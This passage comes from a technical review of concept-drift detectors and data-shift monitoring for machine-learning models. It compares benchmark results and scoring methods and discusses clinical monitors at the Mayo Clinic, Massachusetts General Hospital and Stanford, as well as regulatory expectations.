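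The insect data avoid the main flaw of Electricity, because repeating the previous label is right only 25% of the time in the stream with abrupt changes. In the experiments of Gower-Winter and colleagues, naive Bayes was right 53.6% of the time without restarts, 54.2% when restarted every 60 observations whether or not the data had changed, and 63% to 64% with the best detectors. Detectors can therefore be useful when the changes are real and large, though restarts at longer intervals might have closed part of the gap.

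### Seven label-free detectors on eleven streams

Most research on data streams concerns detectors that monitor a classifier's errors and so need labels. Lukats and colleagues looked for detectors that never need them, even for training. Of the 61 publications they found, they rejected 21 because the method needed labels, 15 because the description was too vague to program reliably, and 15 for other reasons. Two of the ten remaining detectors ran too slowly and one depended too much on chance, so the team tested the other seven on 11 real streams, including Electricity and five of the insect streams.

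Only the insect stream with abrupt changes has exact dates and stable periods in between. For this stream, the team used a score called the mean time ratio:

mean time ratio = (average time between false alarms / average delay) × share of changes detected

The table gives the result for each detector's best settings, with times in observations.

| Detector | Changes detected | Average delay | Average time between false alarms | Mean time ratio |
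|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 2 of 5 | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 5 of 5 | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 4 of 5 | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | 5 of 5 | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
| OCDD | 4 of 5 | 340 | 3,348 | 7.9 |
| IBDD | 3 of 5 | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |
| UDetect | 4 of 5 | 248 | 1,446 | 4.7 |

D3, a classifier two-sample test on sliding windows, raised so few false alarms that it came first by a wide margin despite missing three of the five changes. BNDM, which tests each column of the data separately, found all five. A hospital more concerned about missed changes than false alarms would choose BNDM.

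The score is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, which excludes the best ones. On a synthetic stream with 30 changes, BNDM found every change after an average of 35 observations and raised at most one false alarm, so it received no score.

Lukats and colleagues removed any settings that never raised an alarm or raised one at fixed intervals, and did not score trivial detectors for comparison. A fixed-interval detector would have an estimated mean time ratio of a little over 2, because a change falls on average halfway between two alarms, which makes the delay half the interval. All seven detectors scored higher. However, each figure in the table is the best of 16 to 72 settings, chosen on the same five changes, so luck may have contributed to the lower scores.

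For the other ten streams, the team relied mainly on the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive) that restarted at every alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues later ran trivial alternatives on five of the same streams. The first three columns of results below come from their study, and the last comes from Lukats and colleagues.

| Stream | Repeat previous label | Tree, never restarted | Tree, restarted at fixed intervals | Tree with best label-free detector |
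|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8% | 80.2% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Weather | 68.1% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 25.0% | 54.9% | 40.0% | 66.6% |
| Insects, incremental change | 15.9% | 48.1% | 33.3% | 57.2% |
| Rialto Bridge time lapse | 0.0% | 27.3% | 53.9% | 58.5% |

The label-free detectors beat every trivial alternative on the insects and the bridge, but not on Electricity or the weather data. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different software versions and Lukats and colleagues picked the best settings afterwards. When Gower-Winter and colleagues ran two of the detectors with default settings, the better one still beat the trivial alternatives on the same three streams, by two to five percentage points. On a sixth stream, photographs of outdoor objects, repeating the previous label was right about 90% of the time, while the tree was right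 only 81% of the time with the best detector.

The detectors rank very differently on accuracy than on how well they detect the known changes. IBDD gave the best accuracy on five of the 11 streams but came second to last in mean time ratio. Of the seven detectors, only IBDD can raise a new alarm immediately after the previous one, so its classifier can restart more often than those of the other detectors.

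Lift-per-drift, a measure meant to correct for this, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. One alarm that gains 5 percentage points therefore scores higher than five alarms that together gain 20. Lukats and colleagues found that on every stream the measure favored detectors with few alarms.

The choice of baseline probably adds to this bias. The classifier without a detector learned only from the first 1,000 observations, while the one with a detector kept learning throughout. A detector that raised a single pointless alarm would therefore get credit for all the extra learning. The incremental insect stream changes all the time, yet D3 must have raised only one alarm there in at least some runs. Its best score was 0.36, and with two alarms it could have scored at most 0.28, because its accuracy there never exceeded about 56%.

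Label-free detectors can also raise false alarms on Electricity because of its date column, one of eight columns in the version Lukats and colleagues used. Souza and colleagues note that if a column only ever rises, its values will differ between any two separate windows, whether or not anything of interest has changed. BNDM raises an alarm if even one column differs, and on Electricity it raised alarms at fixed intervals in all 48 of its settings. The date column is a likely reason, much as identification numbers set off the KS test on the Turkish retailer's data.

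### Planting four kinds of drift in real data

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, introduced artificial changes at known points in seven real datasets, including Electricity, the weather data and the 13,910 gas measurements. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, chose a random point in its second half, and changed all the data after it. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and kind of change, with both abrupt and gradual versions.

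An alarm counted as correct if it came within 500 to 2,500 observations of the change, depending on the dataset. The team scored 14 detectors by F1, which combines the share of changes found with the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows the average F1 for abrupt changes. SEED monitors the classifier's errors, which requires labels. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, and STUDD monitors how well a second model imitates the classifier.

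| Planted change | SEED | ABCD(X) | STUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class becomes rarer | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One class receives another class's label | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| The columns change places | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Values above the median of one column disappear | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Some of these results are about what random alarms would achieve. On average, an alarm counts as correct during about 5.5% of a stream. A detector that raised frequent alarms at random would find nearly every change, but only about 5.5% of its alarms would be correct, giving an F1 of about 0.10. STUDD did no better than this on the two changes in the classes. GMA, a detector that needs labels, found 97% to 100% of the abrupt changes, but its F1 was only 0.10 to 0.15, so most of its detections were probably due to chance.

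ABCD(X) scored zero on the swapped labels, as expected, because the inputs had not changed. Its failure on the last row of the table is more surprising, and is a weakness of this detector rather than of label-free monitoring in general. If all values above the median of a continuous column disappear, the KS gap for that column is about 0.5. A KS test on each column would raise an alarm after roughly 20 records, even with a Bonferroni correction for 128 columns, the most in any of the seven datasets. ABCD(X) instead compresses each record and checks how well it can rebuild the record from the compressed version. The remaining records all resemble earlier ones, so it probably rebuilds them as well as before.

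The experiment has two advantages over the insect data. Each result in the table is based on 350 runs rather than five changes. The team also tuned each detector on six datasets before testing it on the seventh, which is closer to a hospital's situation, since a hospital can't tune a detector on future changes.

The main drawback is the shuffling. Repeating the previous label would be right 51% of the time on shuffled Electricity data, compared with 85% in the original order. Read (2018) argues in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* that drift implies that observations depend on time, so a stream with drift cannot consist of independent observations. The planted changes can show which kinds of change a detector can detect, but shuffling also removes the correlation over time that causes so many false alarms in practice, so the false-alarm rates from such a test are likely to be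 too low for real streams.

### Which alarms belong to a change

A detector often raises several alarms after one change, and studies count them differently. Lukats and colleagues treated the first alarm as correct and the others as false. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, propose fixed rules. The first alarm within a set period after a change is correct, further alarms in the same period are repeats that don't count, and all others are false. The score is then

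score = share of changes detected × share of counted alarms that are correct × (1 − average delay / length of the period)

A detector that finds four of five changes, raises one false alarm and takes a quarter of the period on average to detect a change would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Unlike the mean time ratio, this score always lies between 0 and 1 and is defined even for a detector that raises no false alarms.

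The choice of formula can also change the ranking. In the insect test, BNDM's false alarms were 4,927 observations apart on average, so it raised at most 11. With a period of 1,000 observations and every extra alarm counted as false, BNDM would score at least 0.27. D3 had at least two false alarms and only two detections, so it would score at most 0.18, although it led BNDM by a factor of three under the other formula.

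Iovine and colleagues also show that when a detector monitors a classifier's errors, its performance can depend heavily on the classifier. On one synthetic stream, the DDM detector had a mean time ratio of 29.6 with naive Bayes and 1.1 with a Hoeffding tree. To limit this effect, they built a simple standard classifier and ran ten detectors with nine versions of it on 16 datasets. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

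All ten detectors monitor prediction errors, so the results don't show how well label-free detectors perform, although the scoring rules would work for them too. The datasets include eight insect streams. In those where the temperature changes constantly, the rules still require a date for each change, so someone has to choose one moment in a long transition.

### The window decides what counts as a shift

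Gower-Winter and colleagues make a more basic objection, which would hold even with perfect scoring rules. A detector works only from the cases in its windows, not from the true distribution at a given moment, so the choice of windows partly determines whether there is a shift to find.

Their illustration uses a number whose average climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Suppose it climbs steadily and the detector splits the 100 steps into two windows. A split in the middle gives averages of 2.5 and 7.5, and a split after ten steps gives 0.5 and 5.5. The difference is 5 either way, half of the real change, and no other split gives a larger one. The two splits also give different start and end values for the same data.

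Window length matters even more when the data have cycles. In Electricity, the labels follow a 24-hour pattern. A detector that compares the last six hours with the six before will often find a shift, because it compares night with morning. If each window covers 24 hours, the daily pattern cancels out, but a Sunday may still differ from a Monday. Windows of several weeks also cancel out the weekly pattern, but then seasonal differences appear. Lukats and colleagues saw this effect on a synthetic stream with a cycle of 500 observations, where the settings that raised alarms at regular intervals or scored very low often had windows of 100 or 250 observations.

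Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, partly because there is usually no way to verify whether an alarm was right. That conclusion is too strong for a monitor with a specific purpose. For example, whether this March's patients differ from last March's is a clear question, and a two-sample test can help answer it. But their argument does show that no detector can find "the" drift in a stream unless someone decides which periods to compare.

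Their experiments also give reason to doubt that detectors are needed at all. Across 11 streams, a random forest that retrained at regular intervals on all past data had a median rank of 3 among 22 methods, while the best single classifiers with a detector had a median rank of 9. Part of the gap arises because a forest is a stronger kind of classifier. Regular retraining also needs a steady supply of labels. The forest retrained as often as every 50 observations on most streams, which a clinic that waits months for its labels can't do.

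### Missing maintenance logs

None of these studies describes a dataset with maintenance or process logs from a working plant. Such logs could record when staff cleaned or recalibrated a sensor, replaced a part or switched to a new raw material. A team could then check whether an alarm followed each event, and how soon. It could also count the alarms in periods with no logged event, although a log won't include every change.

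In these datasets, the recording times of the gas measurements and the temperatures in the insect trap are the nearest equivalents to what an industrial test would need, but both come from controlled experiments. The hospital records are closer because they include dated changes of software and diagnosis codes.

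## What live hospital monitoring has reported

Researchers can test a monitor for a clinical model by feeding it stored data in date order to see what it would have flagged and how late. They can also run it live, where files can be missing, servers can fail, and someone has to decide what to do about each alarm. CheXstray, its successor MMC+ and a Stanford monitor for brain scans are meant for live use, but their published results come from stored data. A monitor at the Mayo Clinic ran live for two years.

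### Two years at the Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how a data science team monitored Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients in Rochester, Minnesota, will need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory values and patient history, and runs about 80,000 times a day.

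The monitor is a web page of charts and statistical tests that people have to check themselves, because it has no automatic alarm. It uses a KS test to compare the last two weeks of predictions with predictions on the training data. It also compares each input with the training data, using a chi-square test for yes-or-no inputs and a KS test for the rest, and ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them. A longer record marks an input in red if it differs from the training data at the 5% significance level. Other pages show missing values and the number of predictions per day.

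Four team members took monthly turns checking the page every Monday and Thursday. A check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year. If a fault starts at a random time, the next check is, on average, a little under two days away.

The best-documented detection concerned troponin, the blood marker of heart damage. The team noticed that the number of troponin tests seemed to be gradually falling. Doctors were still ordering them, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was missing from the training data, so the model no longer received the results. The team linked the new code to the old input and logged the repair on 30 July 2021. Faust and colleagues don't say when the new code came into use, so the detection delay is unknown. The fault resembles the change of item numbers in Boston in 2008. A simple count of incoming codes would also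 have found it.

The log lists 14 problems from August 2019 to May 2023, and the troponin fault is the only one that was clearly a shift in the data. The other 13 were technical problems, such as a server restart, a slow database and a changed file format. The team compiled the list from old emails as a convenience sample, so it can't show how often each kind of problem occurred.

Faust and colleagues do not report how many inputs turned red or how many of those reflected real problems. Many inputs probably turned red. With 126 inputs tested at the 5% level, about six would turn red even if nothing had changed. If the KS test used every prediction from two weeks, it compared about 1.1 million of them, many for the same patients, so almost any difference would have been statistically significant. The team relied on judgment and discussed shifts by email. One member might dismiss a 5% shift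 in an input that another would want to act on immediately.

The team also couldn't check whether a shift had made the model worse. It had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Faust and colleagues describe the predictions as mostly consistent, with the average rising by only 0.005% a day. If they mean percentage points, the average rose by about 3.7 points in two years, a large increase for a model that gives most patients a probability near zero.

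When something went wrong, the team sent clinical staff a color-coded message. Yellow meant the scores might be unreliable, for example because they were a day old, and staff should use them at their discretion. Red meant staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it. The team has not published how many messages of each color it sent. IT staff normally fixed technical faults the same day, but repairs took up to a week during the pandemic, when some IT staff were on furlough.

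Faust and colleagues planned to have the system email them automatically when a test on the predictions, the inputs or the number of predictions crossed a significance threshold. Unless they corrected for the number of inputs, they would get an email almost every time the tests ran.

### CheXstray and MMC+

*CheXstray* combines three kinds of information about chest X-rays into one score: each image's metadata (such as the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam), an autoencoder's summary of the image, and the model's outputs. For each, it calculates how much a recent window differs from a reference set, using the KS statistic for continuous values and the chi-square statistic for categories. It then standardizes the results, weights them and adds them up. Its developers used these statistics instead of p-values, which they found too noisy.

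They tested it by replaying 11,509 X-rays, taken in Spain in 2014, in date order with simulated drift. The score tracked the model's AUC closely. But a later paper by some of the same researchers acknowledges that real data are more complex and that such a score can be a poor substitute for measuring performance, citing the Ontario experiments of Kore and colleagues.

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) introduced the drift monitor MMC+ in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*. They replayed 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a model for nine findings on the first three months and used October to December 2019 as the reference. MMC+ compared each 30-day window with that reference, moving the window forward one day at a time.

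MMC+ replaces the site-specific autoencoder with a ready-made medical image encoder, so a hospital doesn't have to train its own. It also replaces the test statistics with distances, mainly the Wasserstein distance, and subtracts the distance that two random samples from the reference would show by chance. Each of the three components then contributes

(distance − average distance within the reference) / standard deviation within the reference

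and the score is the average of the three. A score of 0 is typical of the reference period.

The team set the alarm threshold, T, before looking at the pandemic data. They used Cantelli's inequality, by which a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds T with a probability of at most 1/(1 + T²), whatever its distribution. For a limit of 1%, T is about 10. This threshold is very cautious if the mean and standard deviation are right, but they come from a single autumn, with only three separate 30-day windows. The 1% limit also applies to each window, not to a year of daily checks.

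Merkow and colleagues treated 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, as the start of the shift. They report errors as numbers of windows, so the delay can be calculated. The score stayed below 10 for the first 27 daily windows, so the alarm would have sounded around 6 April. By then, nearly all the data in the window dated from after the declaration. A 15-day window would react faster but be noisier.

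The monitor raised no false alarms in 234 windows before the declaration, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Counting back one day per window from 10 March 2020 reaches July 2019, so most of these windows overlap with the data used to train the model or set the reference. Only about 70 end in 2020, and together they contain barely ten weeks of new data.

The replay produced one alarm, which stayed on for the remaining 452 windows, almost 15 months. Merkow and colleagues compared this alarm with the model's AUC, using labels that a language model extracted from the radiologists' reports. The table shows how often the AUC for a finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

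| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 85% | 81% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

When the AUC left its normal range, it got worse for enlarged hearts but better for lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues call a high score "a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts". Even the sensitivity is doubtful for enlarged hearts, since the AUC was already outside its range in 29% of the windows without an alarm. That is about 28 windows, almost the same as the 27 between the declaration and the alarm, so the model may have got worse before the monitor reacted. The comparison also covers only one event, so anything else that changed in spring 2020 would show a similar association with AUC.

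An alarm that stays on can hide the next problem. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%, and the model's AUC for enlarged hearts dropped. The monitor had been in alarm since April, so this change would not have triggered a new alarm. Tracking the share of front-to-back X-rays separately would have detected the change with about 80 images in each window, and the hospital took more than 140 a day. Merkow and colleagues do chart the metadata separately, and they recommend choosing a new reference after staff have investigated a shift. When they tried this with data from late 2020, the score returned to its normal range.

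They also ran two monitors based on p-values on the same data, including the MMD method that Kore and colleagues used. Both repeatedly crossed their alarm thresholds when there was no major shift. The paper shows this in charts but doesn't count the alarms, so the size of MMC+'s advantage is unknown. Four of the authors work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

Because this was a replay, nobody at the hospital received the alarm or had to act on it. Staff in Boston would already have known about the shift in April 2020, so a shift they didn't know about would be a better test.

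### A warning for each brain scan

The Stanford monitor checks one scan at a time. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans, the same task as the commercial model they wanted to monitor. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial model. This requires only the commercial model's answer, not access to its internals, which hospitals usually don't have.

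The team based the thresholds on radiologists' advice and the model's accuracy at each level of agreement. If the model reports a bleed and at most two of the five networks agree with it, the radiologist gets a warning to trust the result less. If the model reports no bleed, the warning appears only when all five networks disagree with it. Full agreement is a sign to trust the result more.

On 2,919 scans, the commercial model was wrong 592 times. At least one network disagreed with it in 454 of these, and all five made the same mistake in the other 138. In 117 of the 138, the model had reported no bleed. (The paper is unclear about whether "positive" and "negative" describe the patient or the prediction, but its accuracy figures fit only if they describe the prediction.) The monitor would have encouraged radiologists to trust 964 negative results, of which these 117, or 12%, were missed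 bleeds. About 45% of the patients in this collection had a bleed. If only 5% did, missed bleeds would make up just under 1% of the trusted negative results.

Fang and colleagues compare the relative gain in accuracy with the share of unnecessary warnings. These are on different scales and hard to weigh against each other, so the table converts both into warnings per 1,000 scans. A warning is useful if the result is wrong, and the gain is calculated as if the radiologist then corrects it.

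| Patients with a bleed | Model reports a bleed: useful | Model reports a bleed: unnecessary | Model reports no bleed: useful | Model reports no bleed: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 4 or 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on negative results aren't worthwhile when bleeds are rare, but that depends on how one weighs missed bleeds against false alarms. In the last row, the model misses about 20 of 50 bleeds, and the monitor flags 4 of them while prompting 14 unnecessary second looks. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and a false report of one as equally bad, but a hospital might well accept the extra looks, since a missed bleed can be fatal.

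A test on a whole window of scans can show that this month's scans differ from last year's, but it can't show which prediction is wrong, and it can't run until the window is full. The Stanford monitor can warn a radiologist who is still looking at the scan. However, like other checks on single images, it could miss a subgroup shift. It could also miss a new scanner that causes all six models to make the same errors.

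Fang and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by tracking the level of agreement over days or months, which would turn the monitor into an output-based shift detector, but they report no results for this. Their monitor took 18,370 labeled scans to train, although the benefit of more data leveled off after about 10,000.

The published test doesn't show how radiologists react to the warnings, how often they correct an error because of one, or how much time unnecessary warnings take up. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the monitor's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. They want policymakers to consider making monitoring a condition for selling such models.

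### What regulators ask for

No US, British or EU rule appears to set a minimum detection rate, maximum false-alarm rate or maximum delay for a drift monitor. Regulators expect manufacturers to monitor their products but let the manufacturers decide the details.

The US FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies and hospitals how they monitor AI devices in use, what prompts a closer look and how they define a decline in performance. The agency was especially interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. The document is not draft or final guidance, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

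The FDA's main document on managing AI devices after approval is still the draft it published in January 2025. In it, the agency expects developers to monitor performance once a product is on the market and identify problems such as drift, according to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing the draft a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. The FDA's work on generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked, among other things, how to monitor them after approval (FDA, 2026).

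One relevant document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance how it will change a model, test the new version and undo an update that makes things worse. A drift alarm could trigger an update, but the plan doesn't ensure that anyone notices when an update is needed.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group on drift hosted by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator. The group says manufacturers have the main responsibility for monitoring, and regulators use audits and other surveillance to check that they do it. The EU's AI Act will probably class AI medical devices as high-risk, which would place duties on both suppliers and the hospitals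 that use the devices.

The group recommends two thresholds, one for a warning and one for action, but gives no numbers because acceptable risk depends on the use. A screening program, for example, may tolerate false positives more readily than an emergency triage tool can tolerate missed cases. That is a good reason not to set one number for all devices, but manufacturers should still have to state the numbers for their own monitors.

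The group also suggests investigating drift by first checking whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in patients or measurements, and then reviewing the labels. The first step needs outcomes, which the Mayo team didn't have. A hospital without them has to start with the second step and may never learn whether the shift did any harm.

A new American project may produce better records. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyze more than 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards, and that hospitals can be recruited until March 2027. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according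 to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Michigan had already decided who could take a device offline before it paused its sepsis alert in April 2020.
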